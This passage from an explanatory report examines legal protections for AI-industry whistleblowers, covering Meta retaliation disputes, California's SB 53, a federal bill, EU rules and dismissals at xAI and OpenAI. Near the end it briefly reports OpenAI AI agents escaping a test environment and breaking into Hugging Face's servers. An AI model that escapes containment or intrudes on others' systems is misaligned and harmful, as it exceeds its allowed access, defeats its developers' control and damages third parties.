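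The two men's lawyers say the evidence strongly indicates retaliation. They have a substantial case, but their letter is advocacy, and much of it concerns what Meta could have done rather than what it did. Meta clearly tried to learn who the anonymous researchers were. In November 2025 it asked Sattizahn about their identities in the New Mexico case, and the court upheld his objection to answering. When Meta cross-examined him in February 2026, it asked him to confirm who Charlie and Delta were. That suggests it had names in mind, but by then it had already given DeFriez notice.

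Another possibility is that Meta wanted to get rid of DeFriez because he was a persistent internal critic, without knowing that he was Charlie. If his manager spoke to him soon after the Post's article appeared, the monitoring began around February 2025, three months before the disclosure to Congress. Such a motive would hardly excuse the company, but it could make retaliation for the disclosure harder to prove.

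Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Zuckerberg and three other Meta executives on 22 July. He asked whether DeFriez and Sevedge's allegations were accurate and whether Meta had ever dismissed anyone for giving information to Congress, according to the committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). He wanted answers by early August, but Meta does not appear to have replied publicly. Grassley also complained that the company had still not fully answered questions he had sent in April 2025 about another whistleblower.

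### Psst's clients from Microsoft and WhatsApp

Psst has worked with former Microsoft employees who objected to the company selling AI tools to oil companies, which could use them to extract more fuel, while it promoted its climate goals. Microsoft has defended its work with the industry as part of a gradual move to cleaner energy. The employees were concerned about how customers used the technology, not about a danger in the AI model itself. Selling software to an oil company is legal, so a complaint to a regulator would have to rest on something else, such as misleading statements to investors about climate. The employees' objections became public through the press, and there is no known ruling on whether Microsoft broke the law.

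Attaullah Baig's case has gone further in court. Baig joined Meta's WhatsApp in 2021 and says he was its head of security. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers took over 100,000 users' accounts a day. He argues that this broke securities law and a 2020 FTC order under which Meta, then called Facebook, paid $5 billion and had to strengthen its privacy protections.

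Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) gives his account of what followed. In January 2024 he wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel, alleging that the central security team had falsified reports. He filed a report with the SEC that November and wrote to Zuckerberg about it in December. He then complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that first handles such claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, within two months of the December letter. He learned of his dismissal on 10 February, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*.

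Psst's Jennifer Gibson and the firm Schonbrun Seplow Harris Hoffman & Zeldes represent Baig. They sued Meta, Zuckerberg and several other executives on 8 September 2025, seeking his job back, lost pay and damages. WhatsApp's Carl Woog replied that Baig had been dismissed for poor performance and was making "distorted claims". Another spokesperson, Zade Alsawah, said Baig was only a software engineering manager with several directors above him. Gibson then sent reporters a press release and emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. His title bears on how much he was in a position to know, though it would not settle whether the allegations were true.

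Alsawah also said that the Labor Department had dismissed Baig's complaint. Baig's lawyers said that more than 180 days had passed without a final decision, which allowed him to go to federal court. Both statements could be true, because OSHA's first finding can be appealed.

On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit, ruling that the complaint, as written, did not describe reports that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects. She left Baig free to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and had not alleged facts supporting securities or wire fraud. His reports also did not concern internal accounting controls, according to Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For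 Now* (2026). The judge did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta had dismissed him.

A lawyer can reduce the risk of such a ruling by connecting a technical danger to a specific legal duty before the employee reports it. Baig sent his first letter to Zuckerberg eight months before Psst was founded, so Psst's lawyers could not have shaped it.

By the end of October 2026, Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the court to dismiss the case permanently. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta argued Baig had repeated theories the court had already rejected and had still not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

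Meta's argument about what the managers knew would be even harder for an anonymous whistleblower to overcome. Baig told Zuckerberg directly that he had gone to the SEC, yet Meta still disputes whether the relevant managers knew. DeFriez and Sevedge tried to keep their names from the company, so to prove retaliation for their disclosure, they would first have to show that the company knew they had made it.

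## What the organisations can and cannot supply of a right to warn

The 2024 open letter asked AI companies for four commitments. Without any company's agreement, Psst and Whistleblower Aid can give an insider part of what the letter's signatories wanted, but neither can cancel a contract or change what the law protects.

### The four principles without the companies' help

The signatories wanted companies to stop making and enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk. A lawyer from either organisation can read an insider's contract and explain which terms a court would probably refuse to enforce. But only a court can strike down a clause, and Bullock and Arnold point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even when the company would lose. The SEC can punish companies whose contracts obstruct reports to it, but it has made such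 cases a lower priority, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise. The agency's awards to whistleblowers also fell steeply, to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

The letter also called for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. Lawyers can take a report to a regulator without naming their client. They could write to a board the same way, but they can't make the board investigate.

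A lawyer can help an insider criticise an employer openly without revealing trade secrets, but can't make the employer tolerate the criticism. Some employees speak up anyway. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. But the number of signatories does little to protect a researcher who has specific evidence about one model.

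The organisations can help least with the demand that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. Their lawyers can explain the risks beforehand and defend the client afterwards, but no US law clearly protects a private-sector AI employee who does this. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a federal bill, calls the result "all-or-nothing" because insiders either stay within official channels, even ones that have failed them, or go public and lose all protection.

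Insiders can also talk to these lawyers in confidence about a danger that breaks no law, but the lawyers can't make a report of that danger a protected disclosure.

### The "independent organization"

The letter called for insiders to be able to approach an "independent organization with relevant expertise", but did not name one or define the term. Psst and Whistleblower Aid are independent of the AI companies, but their expertise is mainly legal. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes technical knowledge and usually access to the model.

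Their role as the insider's lawyers is a bigger obstacle. A body that assesses concerns must be free to tell the company that the insider is wrong. A lawyer who reached that conclusion could tell the company only if the client agreed. The company would also hesitate to give its test results to lawyers who might later sue it. Psst and Whistleblower Aid could not become neutral assessors without giving up the loyalty that makes them safe for insiders to talk to, so neither is the organisation the letter describes.

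AIWI's Third Opinion service comes closer. According to Gitau and colleagues, insiders can use it to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. A lawyer could help word the question safely. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has technical expertise and sometimes sees a company's internal records, but only with the company's permission.

### California's SB 53

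The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, protects some insiders who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

These developers may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also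 involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but not proof. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation, and that order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the judge can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

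Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those the report accuses. This gives insiders part of the anonymous process that the letter demanded. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, warns that companies can probably work out who used the channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try.

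Critics object most to SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI observes that someone who expects a model to kill 49 people apparently has no protection for reporting a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's whistleblower law can cover significant harm to one person. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count either, however large. SB 53 also leaves out contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. And the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a covered employee's report of a danger that is lawful.

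The threshold does not apply when a company breaks SB 53 itself, so Luskin (2025) goes too far in arguing, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, that these limits make the law "all but unusable" for whistleblowers. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Any employee can report a breach under California's general whistleblower law. In 2024, the OpenAI employees who believed the company had failed to follow its own testing protocol had no obvious law to cite, but they could cite SB 53 if OpenAI ignored its published framework today.

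The criticism is much stronger when the danger breaks no law. Nobody can reliably calculate how many people a new model might kill, so a cautious employee has to guess whether the law applies. The state fine for retaliation is also small, at most $10,000 per violation according to LawAI, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more, though LawAI and Luskin disagree about whether the law clearly provides for damages.

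Lawyers at Psst and Whistleblower Aid must also be careful where they send a report. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a "federal authority" and certain people inside the company. Neither LawAI nor Luskin is sure that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and Congress has been one of the main places Whistleblower Aid takes reports.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

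Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version. The bill would protect more people than SB 53 and also cover dangers that are less extreme.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
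|---|---|---|
| Who can report a lawful danger | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| The danger | A catastrophic risk, as defined above | A "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, to which the company has failed to respond appropriately |
| Who can receive the report | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain covered colleagues | The US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and colleagues able to investigate |
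| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees and other remedies under state law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs |
| Contracts | Cannot prevent a covered employee's protected report | Cannot waive the employee's rights or force a dispute into private arbitration |

The bill also covers security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, including a foreign government.

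Gitau and colleagues argue that the words "failed to respond appropriately" would require an employee to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, while an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. They also want the bill to mention equity. By employees' own reports, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, so double back pay might leave out much of what a dismissed employee had lost. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but would not stop it from presenting staff with an intimidating one.

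The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. By early December, Congress did not appear to have enacted either version.

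Psst was one of 22 groups that wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In December 2025 it also signed a letter from the National Whistleblower Center and others (2025), *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, which urged Congress not to offer whistleblower protections in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Whistleblower Aid signed neither letter, but it may still support both positions.

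In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the exchange that Psst had opposed. Their draft law has its own whistleblower section but would also override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Psst and the other signatories had a good argument against such a deal. An employee can report a company for breaking its safety framework because California's SB 53 made that illegal. If Congress overrode SB 53 without creating an equivalent federal duty, the employee would have to show a substantial and specific danger instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer bills to regulate advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

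### Protection in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer because of a report. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting a serious danger may itself be a breach.

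The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. This protection is much closer to the letter's final demand than anything in SB 53 or the federal bill. The EU's AI Office has set up a reporting channel that Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first to specialise in AI. An employee in San Francisco could send evidence through it, but European law would probably not stop an American employer from firing them.

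### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, is suing the company in a California state court. He alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. He says the company fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

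xAI dismissed Kim before SB 53 took effect. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected complaints to a supervisor, so he did not need to have gone to a regulator. But he would need reasonable cause to believe that what he reported was a violation of law. xAI could argue that he disagreed with its priorities and never identified anything illegal, or that it had other reasons to dismiss him. Kim might also argue that his dismissal violated public policy, a claim that California judges developed separately from the whistleblower statutes.

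SB 53 might not have helped him much even if it had been in force. In the months before news of the lawsuit, people had caused a worldwide uproar by using Grok to digitally undress others in photographs. Such images can greatly harm the people in them, but that harm does not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic.

### Talking to METR

The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 raise a different question, because two of the three dismissed researchers had been involved in an investigation that included outsiders. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the incident.

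Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation. He said OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally and without details. Mikita Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Jasmine Wang, whose account did not involve METR, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, although she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

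OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

Whoever is right, METR is not a protected recipient under SB 53, because it is not a government body and had no authority over the researchers as their employer. California law might protect any reports the researchers also made to their managers about a violation of law or a catastrophic risk, but their public accounts do not establish that they made any.

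The federal bill has the same gap. Gitau and colleagues propose extending it to anyone who is given access to a company's unreleased AI system under a written agreement with the company. That would protect METR's researchers if they reported a danger to the government, but an OpenAI employee who described the danger to METR would still be unprotected unless Congress also added evaluators to the list of recipients.

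Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so more employees may soon face this problem. A lawyer can advise them to get written approval for what they share. The approval would be useful evidence in a dispute about authorisation, but the company could still give another reason for a dismissal.

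### Internal channels and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to want employees to raise concerns internally first. Colleagues can check the evidence quickly and may know something the employee does not, and the company can fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. Debevoise advises employers to respond promptly, protect the reporter's anonymity and include people who understand AI in the investigation.

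The letter's signatories accepted that insiders should first try an anonymous process, provided it reaches regulators and an independent organisation as well as the company's board. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that insiders should be able to get concerns addressed without trusting the company alone to handle them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, said the company told him that a memo he had written about security was why he was being fired rather than just warned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, treats that as retaliation, if the account is true. OpenAI has denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his dismissal.

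Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit who can receive a report. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take valuable technical secrets to competitors. They think the federal bill sensibly avoids this by protecting reports of dangers only when employees make them to appropriate officials or people inside the company. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law.

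Saunders offers a partial answer by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. He defines a trade secret as information that could help another organisation copy a system and make the company lose its competitive advantage. This excludes internal discussions and many details of safety measures. Someone could therefore reveal that a model had failed a safety test without explaining how the company built it. The distinction is harder to apply when the test result itself would give competitors or attackers useful information.

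An insider who is unsure can show the material to a lawyer first. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act therefore gives clients of Psst and Whistleblower Aid useful protection when they suspect a crime or a breach of regulations, but much less when the danger they want to report breaks no law.

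Some warnings don't require revealing secrets. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned publicly about where AI was heading and drew lawmakers' attention. According to NPR, the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already made public, contributed to his decision. But an employee who had seen the danger before the break-in would have had to reveal confidential information to explain what was wrong.
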